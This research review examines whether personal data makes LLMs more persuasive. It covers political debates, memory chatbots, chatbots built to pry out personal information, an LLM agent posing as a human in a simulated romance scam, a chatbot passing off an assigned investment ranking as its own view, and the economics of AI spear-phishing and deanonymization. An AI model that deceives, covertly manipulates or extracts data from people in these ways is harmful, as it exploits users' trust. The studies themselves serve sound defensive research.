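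That is equivalent to about 3 points on a 100-point scale, several times the gain in the British study. However, the plausible range runs from about 0.3 to 6 points, and there is reason to suspect that the true figure is near the bottom. In the team's statistical model, people in the group with both details started about 0.16 points below comparable people in the control group and finished only 0.04 points above them. The team had assigned people at random, so the lower start was probably chance, and some of the gap would have disappeared when people answered the questions again, even if the details had done nothing.

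Xi and colleagues also report that the combination worked mainly on people who already thought the food fairly safe. The gain was 0.26 points for those 257 people and 0.16 for the 556 who saw more risk. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not show that tailoring works better on people who are already sympathetic.

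Timm and colleagues had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, on topics such as space tourism. A plain version of the chatbot moved people toward its position 42.7% of the time, while a version given their demographics and personality scores did so 34.0% of the time. That is a difference of about three people, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with personal details helping a lot, hurting a lot or making no difference.

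The paper's abstract features a third version of the chatbot, which succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 32% for an argument written by a human. This version had personal details, but it also used invented statistics, and three AI agents planned each reply together. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered, or whether any did.

### What a chatbot learns without a profile

A good objection to all these comparisons is that a chatbot that starts with no information about someone soon gets some from the conversation. If a man says he opposes a bus lane because he drives his mother to hospital, any competent LLM will respond to that reason. The "generic" conversation is then partly personalized, so the experiment measures only the value of having information about him before the conversation starts.

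In most of the trials, even the chatbots used for comparison received some information about each person. In the Chinese study, everyone, including the control group, began by telling the chatbot what worried them about genetically modified food. Timm and colleagues gave even their plain chatbot each person's opening opinion and a short explanation of it. In the British experiments, the models that weren't given personal details still received everything people wrote during the conversation.

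In Salvi's debates, by contrast, the team picked at random which side each person argued. What people typed may therefore have revealed little about their real views, so a profile could have helped GPT-4 more than in an ordinary conversation. The team also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the choice of points matters more when a persuader can make only a few. The researchers suspect that the personal details affected which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style was about the same with and without them. These conditions might explain why their estimate was larger than the British one, if the difference was not due to chance.

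The British study offers a partial test of the objection. In its first experiment, the personalized models were given people's written reasons at the start, while the others could get them only from the conversation. Having the reasons from the start changed the effect by 0.06, –0.06 and 0.62 points in three comparisons. Only the last of these, with GPT-4o, was distinguishable from zero, so having the reasons in advance adds little. But both kinds of model could respond to those reasons once the person brought them up, so the experiment doesn't show how much responding to them adds.

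GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive. For both models, this difference was about a third of the conversation's total effect. Some of it probably came from answering people's own arguments. But the conversations also took longer and gave the models room for more facts, so those answers probably added less than 3 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, although their study could have missed an advantage of about a point.

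Research on conspiracy theories is often the main example of how well tailored arguments can work. Timm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an LLM durably reduced belief in such theories. The LLM responded to the evidence each believer found convincing. The success of these conversations does not by itself show how much of the effect came from tailoring and how much came from good evidence. A thorough rebuttal of the theory's most popular arguments might have persuaded a believer just as well.

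A cleaner experiment would have some people talk with an LLM and others read the transcript of a conversation between the same LLM and someone else who shared their opinion. Both groups would see the same amount of evidence, but only the first would get answers to their own points. If the transcripts persuaded people nearly as well, the advantage of conversation would come mostly from its length and content.

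Until someone runs that test, 0.43 points is best understood as what a dossier adds for a persuader who can already talk with the person, not as the value of all personal information. For an AI system trying to change political opinions, getting someone to talk probably helps more than buying data about them.

### Other details, other people, newer models

Some researchers think these experiments used the wrong details. According to Xi and colleagues, Teeny and Matz would rather tailor arguments to personality, moral values and existing beliefs than to demographics. This is a fair criticism of Salvi's debates, in which GPT-4 was given only six demographic and political facts. It is less convincing against the British study, in which the models were given people's own explanations of their opinions and were still little more persuasive.

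People's reactions during a conversation might be more useful for persuading them than fixed facts about them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, and the chatbot received these measurements in two of them. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. On a seven-point scale, the average difference was 0.57 points, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 1.07.

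That would be a very large effect compared with those of other personal details, but the experiment does not show that the measurements caused it. In the conversations with measurements, and only in those, the team also instructed the chatbot to work out the person's emotional state and adjust its tone. The chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements in those conversations, which could have made it more persuasive even if it had misread everyone's feelings. The team could have tested this by giving it another person's heart rate. With only 24 people, the experiment justifies little more than a larger trial.

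None of these studies used private vulnerabilities such as debt, grief or loneliness. They also mostly measured opinions on public issues, which people can discuss without revealing much about themselves. A detail about someone's debts might matter far more in a conversation about a loan.

The participants also differed from real targets. They had agreed to take part for money, so the LLM never had to get their attention or persuade them to answer a stranger. In emails, using a person's name seems to help most by getting their attention. These experiments could not detect that kind of benefit, so they may understate how much personal details help someone who has to start the conversation.

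Other features of the experiments may make the conversations seem more persuasive than they are. Moving a slider takes no effort, and some people may do it out of politeness or because they guess what the researchers want. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. So the conversations did change some opinions, but the immediate ratings exaggerate how much. It is harder to say whether this affects the comparison between personalized and generic conversations, because the same people-pleasing should occur in both.

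The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none was released that year. Salvi's team used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The newest models in the British study were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Even the two studies published in 2026 used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Newer models may be better at working out which details matter and leaving out the rest, as Timm and colleagues expect. The British results are weak evidence for this. In the third experiment, which used the newest models, personal details in the instructions added 0.77 points, more than the average. But the plausible range was 0.12 to 1.42, and an older version of GPT-4o had already gained 0.62 in the first experiment, so there is no clear trend. Newer models should also argue better without personal details, so the details would have less to add. The average gain would have to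 grow more than fivefold to match what the 2025 models gained from an instruction to use facts.

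## Trust and disclosure when an AI system knows the user

Most people in those political experiments talked with a chatbot for about ten minutes. An everyday assistant may talk with the same person hundreds of times, and some assistants now store facts from earlier conversations. Researchers worry that this could start a cycle of growing trust and disclosure. A chatbot that remembers a woman's divorce may seem closer to her than one that has to ask about it again, so she tells it things she would not tell a stranger. Whoever controls the chatbot can then use what she has said to steer her, and she may be less on guard because she is used to confiding in it.

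Part of this idea comes from research on friendship. Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973) holds that people grow close by telling each other more things, and more intimate ones. The loop depends on the same process happening with software, and on the software's knowledge of the person starting it. Both are assumptions that could be wrong. The last step could also fail, since people may confide in a chatbot and still ignore its advice.

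To test the loop, researchers have to distinguish trust, reliance and self-disclosure. Trust is an attitude, such as feeling comfortable with an assistant or believing that it is honest. Reliance means following its advice in a decision, and self-disclosure means telling it facts about oneself. A person can trust a doctor but not take the prescribed pills, or follow a navigation app without trusting it.

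### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether people feel closer to a chatbot that knows them. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They discussed their relationships with other people, on topics such as setting boundaries.

All participants first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. The team then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey chatbot received a description of the person, written by an LLM from the questionnaire. Participants rated both personalized chatbots as clearly more tailored to them than the control.

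People felt about as close to the two personalized chatbots as to the control. Averaged over the five days, they felt 0.03 points closer to the memory chatbot than to the control, and 0.06 points closer to the survey chatbot. The plausible ranges for these differences reach about 0.3 points. Closeness ratings for the control chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last, and ratings for the other two rose at about the same rate. Personalization might therefore add as much closeness as two extra days of acquaintance, but hardly more.

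The team concludes that repeated exposure drove closeness more than personalization did. The personalization finding is more secure because it compares randomly assigned groups. Everyone had five sessions, so the trial could not compare the effect of repeated exposure with a group that answered the same questions without the conversations. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of people who dropped out, some of whom may have grown less fond of the chatbot.

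The table gives the differences from the control group for most of the other outcomes, in points on each measure's own scale. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance fewer than 5 times in 100 if personalization had no effect.

| Outcome | Memory chatbot | Survey chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure, by questionnaire | 0.00 | –0.04 |
| Stated uptake of advice, first day | –0.34* | –0.39* |
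| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48* | +0.28 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | –0.08 | –0.07 |
| Regret about what they shared or decided | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | –0.19 | –0.06 |
| Finding the chatbot competent, first day | –0.03 | +0.01 |
| Finding its responses appropriate, first day | –0.06 | –0.07 |
| Finding it friendly and pleasant | –0.03 | –0.02 |
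| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | –0.22* | –0.15* |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | –0.18* | –0.03 |
| Thinking it acceptable to share intimate facts with AI | –0.10 | –0.14 |

With 26 comparisons, one or two should be statistically significant by chance alone. A figure caption in the paper suggests that the survey chatbot may have increased regret and that the memory chatbot seemed less creepy, but the tests support neither claim. If anything, the clearest differences are evidence against the loop, since people with personalized chatbots were less ready to take advice at first and less approving of seeking it from chatbots.

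The two rows on suggestions come from a task after the last session, in which the chatbot proposed uses for a household object. Some of the uses were impossible, and the team told people that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. People with personalized chatbots rejected the impossible uses about as well as the control group did. The memory group accepted more of the plausible uses, which was reasonable given the bonus.

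One result suggests that the kind of personalization matters. After five days, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group had not. The survey group was also 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a chatbot that remembers conversations could isolate people more than one that works from a questionnaire.

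An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which the DeepMind team summarizes, varied a chatbot's access to past conversations and how strongly it sought a relationship. Relationship-seeking behaviour had some effect on people's attachment to the chatbot. Access to past conversations did not make the chatbot more appealing, but it did lead people to see it more as a friend than as a tool. In both trials, a chatbot's knowledge of the person did little to create closeness, and in the earlier one, relationship-seeking behaviour did more.

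### Getting people to talk about themselves

Akbulut's team measured disclosure in two ways, and the results differed. When asked how deep and intimate their conversations had been, people in the three groups gave similar answers. But when the team used software to count personal disclosures in what people typed, the memory group averaged 3.34, about 10% more than the control group's 3.04. The count also grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16.

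If memory had no effect, a difference in growth this large would arise by chance about once in 100 times. The evidence is weaker than that sounds, because the test was exploratory and the team did not adjust it for the number of outcomes. The difference in averages just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

If the effect is real, closeness probably did not cause it, since the memory group felt no closer to the chatbot. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot with memory can ask follow-up questions, such as how yesterday's quarrel ended, and the answers reveal more personal facts. The count also does not measure how sensitive the facts were. One mention of a debt would be more useful to a manipulator than ten mentions of a sister's cooking.

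A chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about a user can still draw out personal facts. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open LLMs with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct ones asked for it openly. A third group answered people's questions before asking their own, so that people got something in return. The fourth group, which the team called reciprocal, also offered sympathy and reassurance and told short stories about other people's experiences.

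All three prying versions collected far more personal information than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of the people who talked with them revealed something personal. In a separate comparison, only 24% filled in any part of a form that offered a more personalized chat in exchange for personal facts. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Few revealed their income or health problems, but a job title is the kind of fact that made mock phishing messages more convincing in the Brigham Young studies.

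The ordinary chatbot collected fewer personal facts than the others mostly because it seldom asked for them. Comparing the three prying chatbots is more informative, since they asked about equally often. The direct and answer-first versions collected the most facts, although the paper's abstract calls the social (reciprocal) approach the most effective. But people found the direct and answer-first versions riskier, and some gave them false answers. The team confirmed 40 cases of false information by checking what people had typed, mostly against the recruitment service's records. The direct and answer-first chatbots accounted for 33 of them, the reciprocal one for 4 and the ordinary one for 3.

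People complained about the questions in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the answer-first one. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". The team found no such complaints about the reciprocal chatbot, which people trusted about as much as the ordinary one, although a few found its stories artificial. So a friendly manner made people more truthful and less suspicious than a blunt one, though it did not get them to say more. A manipulator might well prefer that, because a wrong detail can expose a pretext.

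None of these chatbots had any prior information about the people they talked with, so all these differences came from what the chatbots asked and how. Long before LLMs, Moon (2000) had already reported in *Intimate Exchanges* that people revealed more intimate things to a computer that had first given some information about itself. People are in the habit of returning a confidence, so a computer can draw out disclosures without having any facts about them.

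People may also become more willing to share personal information as they get used to an AI system. Over the five days of the DeepMind trial, agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with an AI system rose by 0.74 points on average, and personalization made no clear difference. Someone collecting personal data may therefore gain more from having people return every day than from remembering what they said. However, the trial had no comparison group that went without conversations, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the chatbot.

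### Following advice without trusting it more

People who have confided in a chatbot might still not follow its advice. In the DeepMind trial, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

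That explanation could fit the survey chatbot but not the memory chatbot, which had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. As the team notes, the memory chatbot already had instructions on how to personalize its replies, and these may have changed how it gave advice. If so, that change caused at least part of the drop. The paper reports that the gap had narrowed considerably by the end. Its estimates imply that about half of it remained in the survey group on the fifth day, and about three-quarters in the memory group.

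The flood-defence experiment by Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's use of personal details and its tone separately. One version explained its points through the person's work, studies or hobbies. Another had a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis. A third did both, and a plain version did neither. All four made the same arguments against the experts.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (0–100 scale) | Rejected the budget after first approving it |
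|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Tied to the person's background | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Both | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant was less persuasive than the plain version when it only knew the user's background or only sounded friendly. When it did both, it was not clearly different from the plain version, so the two effects seem to have cancelled out. These results show no sign that knowing someone's background makes an assistant more persuasive, even when it also sounds friendly.

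The team suggests several explanations, none of which the experiment can confirm. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which could help when people are trying to judge a budget accurately. Praise and personal references may have made the other versions look as if they were trying to persuade, and emojis may have made the warm ones look less competent. The personal references may also have diluted the arguments. They added about 21 words to each answer, and analogies with someone's hobby contain no information about flood defences. But the references lengthened the warm assistant's answers by just as much without making it less persuasive, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a formal one.

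None of this detectably changed people's trust in the assistant, measured either as comfort with relying on it or as belief that it was honest and unbiased. People who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less honest and unbiased, but were more likely to end up agreeing with it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some of the people who switched might have done so anyway.

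Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, got a very different result. They asked 240 American investors to rank three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed the ranking with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the person thought, and the chatbot presented it as its own judgement.

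The chatbot tied its arguments to facts such as age, job, income and values for half of the participants. Independently of this, it matched its style to the personality of half of all participants. For everyone, it used the same evidence about the companies and had the person's first ranking and the reasons for it. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of adding a profile when the chatbot already has the person's views on the question.

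People were 1.7 times as likely to change their ranking when the chatbot used the profile (59.2%, compared with 35.0% when it didn't). They also moved further toward the chatbot's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points instead of 0.98, where 4 points would be a complete reversal. The share who changed their ranking was also higher when the chatbot matched its style to the person's personality (53.3%, compared with 40.8%), but that difference could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the team tested.

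People did not trust the chatbot more when it used their profile, and they rated its intelligence and the quality of its answers about the same. But they reported that it had influenced them more (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. However, people gave this rating after ranking the companies again, so those who had changed their minds may simply have been describing what they had just done. The experiment does not show that they noticed the influence in time to resist it.

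The profile made practically no difference on another measure, people's ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company. These ratings shifted towards the chatbot's view by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it. The profile may have changed the order of companies that people considered nearly equal without making the one the chatbot favoured much more attractive. Participants also had no money at stake.

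Personal facts most likely helped here, but not in the flood-defence experiment, because they had more to do with the decision. Someone's age and income are good reasons to prefer a safer or riskier investment, while an analogy with gardening is no reason to reject a flood budget. Choices between close options are also easier to change. If relevance is the explanation, the profile helped by supplying reasons, as it might in honest advice. But the researchers had chosen the ranking the chatbot argued for without regard to the person, and the chatbot would have used the same age and income to argue for any of the six rankings.

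### A simulated romance scam

Con artists who build a relationship before asking for money depend on the whole loop of trust and disclosure. In a romance-baiting scam, they befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then steer the person towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage with 22 people, mostly from a university community. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an LLM agent designed to text like a person. Both partners followed similar plans for building rapport, and the conversations stayed platonic.

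People trusted the LLM agent more than the human partner. The difference was clear for emotional trust and sense of connection, but not for how reliable they considered each partner. On the last day, each partner asked the person to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% (10 people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (4 people).

That gap is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Each person received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many agreed to both. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's, and about 18 times in 100 if none of them did. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have wanted one more than the other.

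The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who texted as part of their jobs, so they were not much like professional scammers. The agent could give every conversation its full attention. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages and described it as caring and a good listener. If closeness grows with contact, as it seemed to in the DeepMind trial, the extra messages could explain much of the extra trust.

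Neither partner began with a profile of the person, and both could learn from the conversation, so the agent's advantage seems to have come from its attentive manner and constant availability. The agent had summaries of earlier days, but it still forgot a participant's name once and introduced itself a second time by mistake. People accepted a simple apology. The experiment does not show how well the agent would have done with no memory at all, though people would presumably lose patience if they had to repeat personal details every day.

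Real scammers collect personal details early, both to seem close to their targets and to decide whom to pursue. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. One described having to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The scam team then used the answers to pick out people who had money and seemed lonely, responsive and unsuspicious, and dropped the rest.

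This is targeting. None of the experiments on trust could measure its added effect, because the researchers either assigned people to chatbots at random or gave everyone the same two partners.

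## How much automated personalization adds to fraud

An AI system could look up many of the facts that scam teams now draw out in conversation, and do it for thousands of people before sending the first message. The argument that this will greatly increase fraud has five premises:

1. Personal details make fraudulent messages succeed more often.
2. AI systems can find those details cheaply and accurately.
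3. AI systems can turn the details into convincing messages.
4. More clicks and replies mean more people losing money.
5. Defences do not absorb the increase.

A weakness in any of these premises limits how much extra fraud to expect. Phishing trials support the premise that personal details help. In the best like-for-like comparison, messages with such details got about 1.8 times as many clicks. Researchers have tested the other premises less, and have hardly tested whether more clicks lead to greater losses.

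### Building profiles from public traces

In the 101-person phishing experiment, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopped after two to five sources, and wrote a profile. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described the wrong person. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes per person on the search and another 10 on the email, while the AI system did both for about four cents.

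A fraudster working on strangers would probably do worse than 88%. The participants had told the team their university and field, which made even people with common names easy to find. The researchers also scored their own tool. They scored at most 51 profiles, so the plausible range from chance alone is at least as wide as 77% to 94%. The Braunschweig search started with only an email address and found public information for just 52% of staff. Czybik and colleagues did not measure how accurate their profiles were, but after reading the emails they named profile quality as the main weakness.

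A wrong personal detail can expose a fraudster's pretext, but this matters much less to a mass sender than to someone planning a single large fraud against one finance director. Each failed email costs the mass sender only a few cents unless the recipient raises the alarm.

Staff pages rarely mention debts or illnesses, but people do write about them under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt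 cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6.

These users had never tried to hide who they were, and the team expects most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify. In a second test, the agent worked from interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It correctly named 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could verify.

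Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab and colleagues' earlier observation that LLMs mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The models make work that was already possible cheaper. But even $1.50 is 50 times the cost of a complete Braunschweig email. A fraudster might pay that to learn a wealthy person's secrets, but would be unlikely to pay it to send an ordinary fake invitation.

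### What an extra click costs

LLMs have the advantage of a lower price, but they have not used personal details especially well in the trials so far. In the Braunschweig trial, a human expert with the same facts got more than twice as many clicks as the LLM. In the workplace survey by Francia and colleagues, each added level of detail made GPT-4o's emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale.

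A simple formula shows how price and persuasiveness trade off:

profit = messages sent × (success rate × average gain − cost per message)

The success rate here is the share of messages that end in a loss for the recipient. It equals the click rate multiplied by the conversion rate, which is the share of clicks that lead to a loss.

Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on web searches and estimated that renting the computing power would cost $100, for a total of $120 for 4,010 emails, or about three cents each. Most of the computing time went into reading web pages and building profiles. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of writing each email with GPT-4o at only $0.002 to $0.004.

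Tailoring 1,000 emails at the Braunschweig price costs $30. A like-for-like gain of 4.5 percentage points would mean about 45 extra clicks, or 67 cents per extra click. The human expert took seven minutes per email, which costs $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 emails would cost $3,500 and bring in about 184 more clicks than generic ones, or $19 per extra click.

Whether the cheaper click is the better choice depends on what the fraudster runs out of first. A fraudster targeting one company with 500 employees, for example, cannot add more targets, so the only way to get more clicks is to write better emails. Switching from a generic email to an LLM-tailored one pays if a click is worth more than 67 cents, while switching from the LLM to the human expert pays only if a click is worth more than about $25.

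Now suppose that the fraudster has millions of addresses but only $1,000. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about one cent, because spammers must keep buying new internet domains to get past filters. Adding that cent to the cost of writing gives these results:

| Email | Cost per email | Emails for $1,000 | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 100,000 | 5,900 |
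| Tailored by LLM | $0.04 | 25,000 | 2,600 |
| Tailored by human | $3.51 | 285 | 69 |

The generic email gets the most clicks here despite being the least convincing. Filters can recognize 100,000 copies of the same message more easily than 25,000 different ones, though. But an LLM can reword a generic email for every recipient without any information about them, so the advantage of varied messages comes from automated writing and not from personal detail.

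### From clicks to losses

None of the phishing trials measured money lost. Heiding and colleagues instead estimated it from conversion rates in legitimate online marketing (0.6% to 7.9% across industries, with a median of 2.35%) and an industry estimate of $136 per successful attack. The next table applies those assumptions to the Braunschweig click rates to estimate the profit from emailing a fixed list of 1,000 people, leaving out the cost of sending.

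| Clicks that lead to a loss | Value of a click | Generic | Tailored by LLM | Tailored by human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | $48 | $55 | –$3,300 |
| 2.35% | $3.20 | $189 | $302 | –$2,730 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | $634 | $1,087 | –$900 |

Tailoring emails with an LLM earns the fraudster an extra $7 per thousand emails at the lowest conversion rate, which is hardly worth the effort, and an extra $453 at the highest. The human expert loses money at every rate, which helps explain why criminals have mostly reserved careful, manually written phishing for valuable targets.

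The table also assumes that a click is equally likely to lead to a loss whichever kind of email it came from. The gain from LLM tailoring disappears if clicks on tailored emails lead to losses only 57% as often as clicks on generic ones. Indiana students entered their passwords for an apparent friend, which suggests that tailoring can still work well after the click, but nobody has compared these rates for LLM-written emails.

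Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of the 101-person study, that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Much of that multiple arises because their economic model, as described in the earlier version, counts 30 minutes of expert time for every recipient, although the human experts wrote a single email for their whole group of about 25 people.

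In the case most favourable to phishing, the model estimates a profit of about $6 an hour for the experts and $339 for the automated system. Spreading the experts' 30 minutes over 25 recipients raises their profit to about $285 an hour and reduces AI's advantage to a factor of 1.2. The real advantage is probably larger, because one email would suit a larger and more varied audience less well, but the experiment gives no good reason to put it near 50.

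The team's estimate of how many people an attacker must email to break even is just as sensitive to the click rate. Building the tool took about 260 hours, worth roughly $16,000. At the median conversion rate and Russian wages, the attacker would recover that after emailing about 10,000 people if 54% of them clicked. With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig, the attacker would have to email about 84,000 people, and at the lowest conversion rate would never recover the money. But newer models can do much of the programming, so building such a tool probably costs less today.

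### Why fraudsters leave most people alone

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, explains why most people escape most attacks. It distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so to compete, a targeted attacker has to find people who are worth much more than average, and there are few of them. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull up the average.

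Automated personalization weakens this distinction. A Braunschweig email contained facts about one person, as a targeted attack would, but cost three cents. At that price, criminals may find it worthwhile to target people who were never worth half an hour of their time.

Writing the first message is only part of a scammer's work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at what happens after somebody replies. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer may then spend days corresponding with a person who never pays. If each reply costs C to pursue and each victim brings a net gain of G, pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only if the share who eventually pay is greater than C / (G + C). If 1% pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

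Scammers use the crude story about a Nigerian fortune because it puts off nearly everyone except those most likely to pay. Of the scam emails in one online collection, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although most people associate the country with this kind of fraud. A more plausible story would attract more replies, but many would come from people who later became suspicious.

A more convincing message can lose money if humans have to answer the replies. LLMs change this more by answering replies than by personalizing the first email. If each reply costs $20 in labour to pursue and a victim brings in $1,000, the scam breaks even when about 2% of those who reply pay. If an LLM cuts the cost to 20 cents, 0.02% is enough. The scammer then no longer needs an absurd story to put off sceptics and can afford to attract as many replies as possible. The simulated romance scam suggests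 that LLMs can already handle the long process of building trust.

Personal details can also help a scammer choose whom to pursue. Herley's model shows how valuable this could be when few people are vulnerable. Suppose one person in 100,000 would fall for a scam, and each success earns 100 times the cost of an attempt. If a scammer, given one vulnerable person and one other, can tell which is which 90% of the time, the most profitable strategy is to pursue only 0.19% of vulnerable people, because pursuing more would waste too much effort on everyone else. With 99% accuracy, the most profitable strategy reaches 32% of vulnerable people.

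Herley doubted that criminals could become that accurate at identifying vulnerable people, because they would need to learn from many known victims and rare scams have few. An LLM might be able to judge vulnerability from someone's posts without data on past victims, but none of the profiling experiments tested this.

Even if AI does all the writing and choosing, other limits on fraud remain. Herley points out that criminals steal bank passwords by the millions but still have to recruit people to move the money out of the accounts. If a gang can launder only ten payments a week, doubling the number of people who click its links will not double its thefts, though it may steal from richer people instead.

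### What reported losses show

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Phishing and spoofing was the most common complaint but accounted for only 1% of the losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
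| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $19 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $10 million |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $893 million |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. This fraud may begin with a phishing email, so the phishing row understates the harm phishing does. Even so, victims lose most of the money to frauds that involve a relationship or a conversation rather than a single click. The experiments that best isolate the effect of personal details are about phishing, which has the smallest losses in the table.

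Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of all losses, and investment scams make up 71% of those AI-related losses. The FBI believes many victims of investment scams do not realize how much AI was involved, which would make the true share higher. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer advertised AI trading software. The report does not separate scams that used AI to personalize messages from those that used it to fake a celebrity's face.

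The growth in losses is weak evidence either way. Reported losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before LLM chatbots were in wide use, and by 21% to 33% a year afterwards, but the largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025. Cryptocurrency, people's willingness to report and the growth of organized scam centres could all have affected these figures.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count of fraud. It told Congress that consumers submitted 3 million reports and lost $15.9 billion in 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). About half of the money went to investment scams, and consumers lost the most to scams that began on social media, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The FTC (2026) puts losses to scammers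 posing as businesses, officials or others at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would count some losses twice.

Both totals leave out unreported losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to use the same multiplier as the total and to add no new evidence about how often criminals use AI.

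### Lists of likely victims

In real cases, criminals use personal data mainly to choose their targets and to sound official. In recovery scams, fraudsters contact people who have already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee, so the most useful detail about these victims is that someone has cheated them before. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that sum may include money people lost in the original scam.

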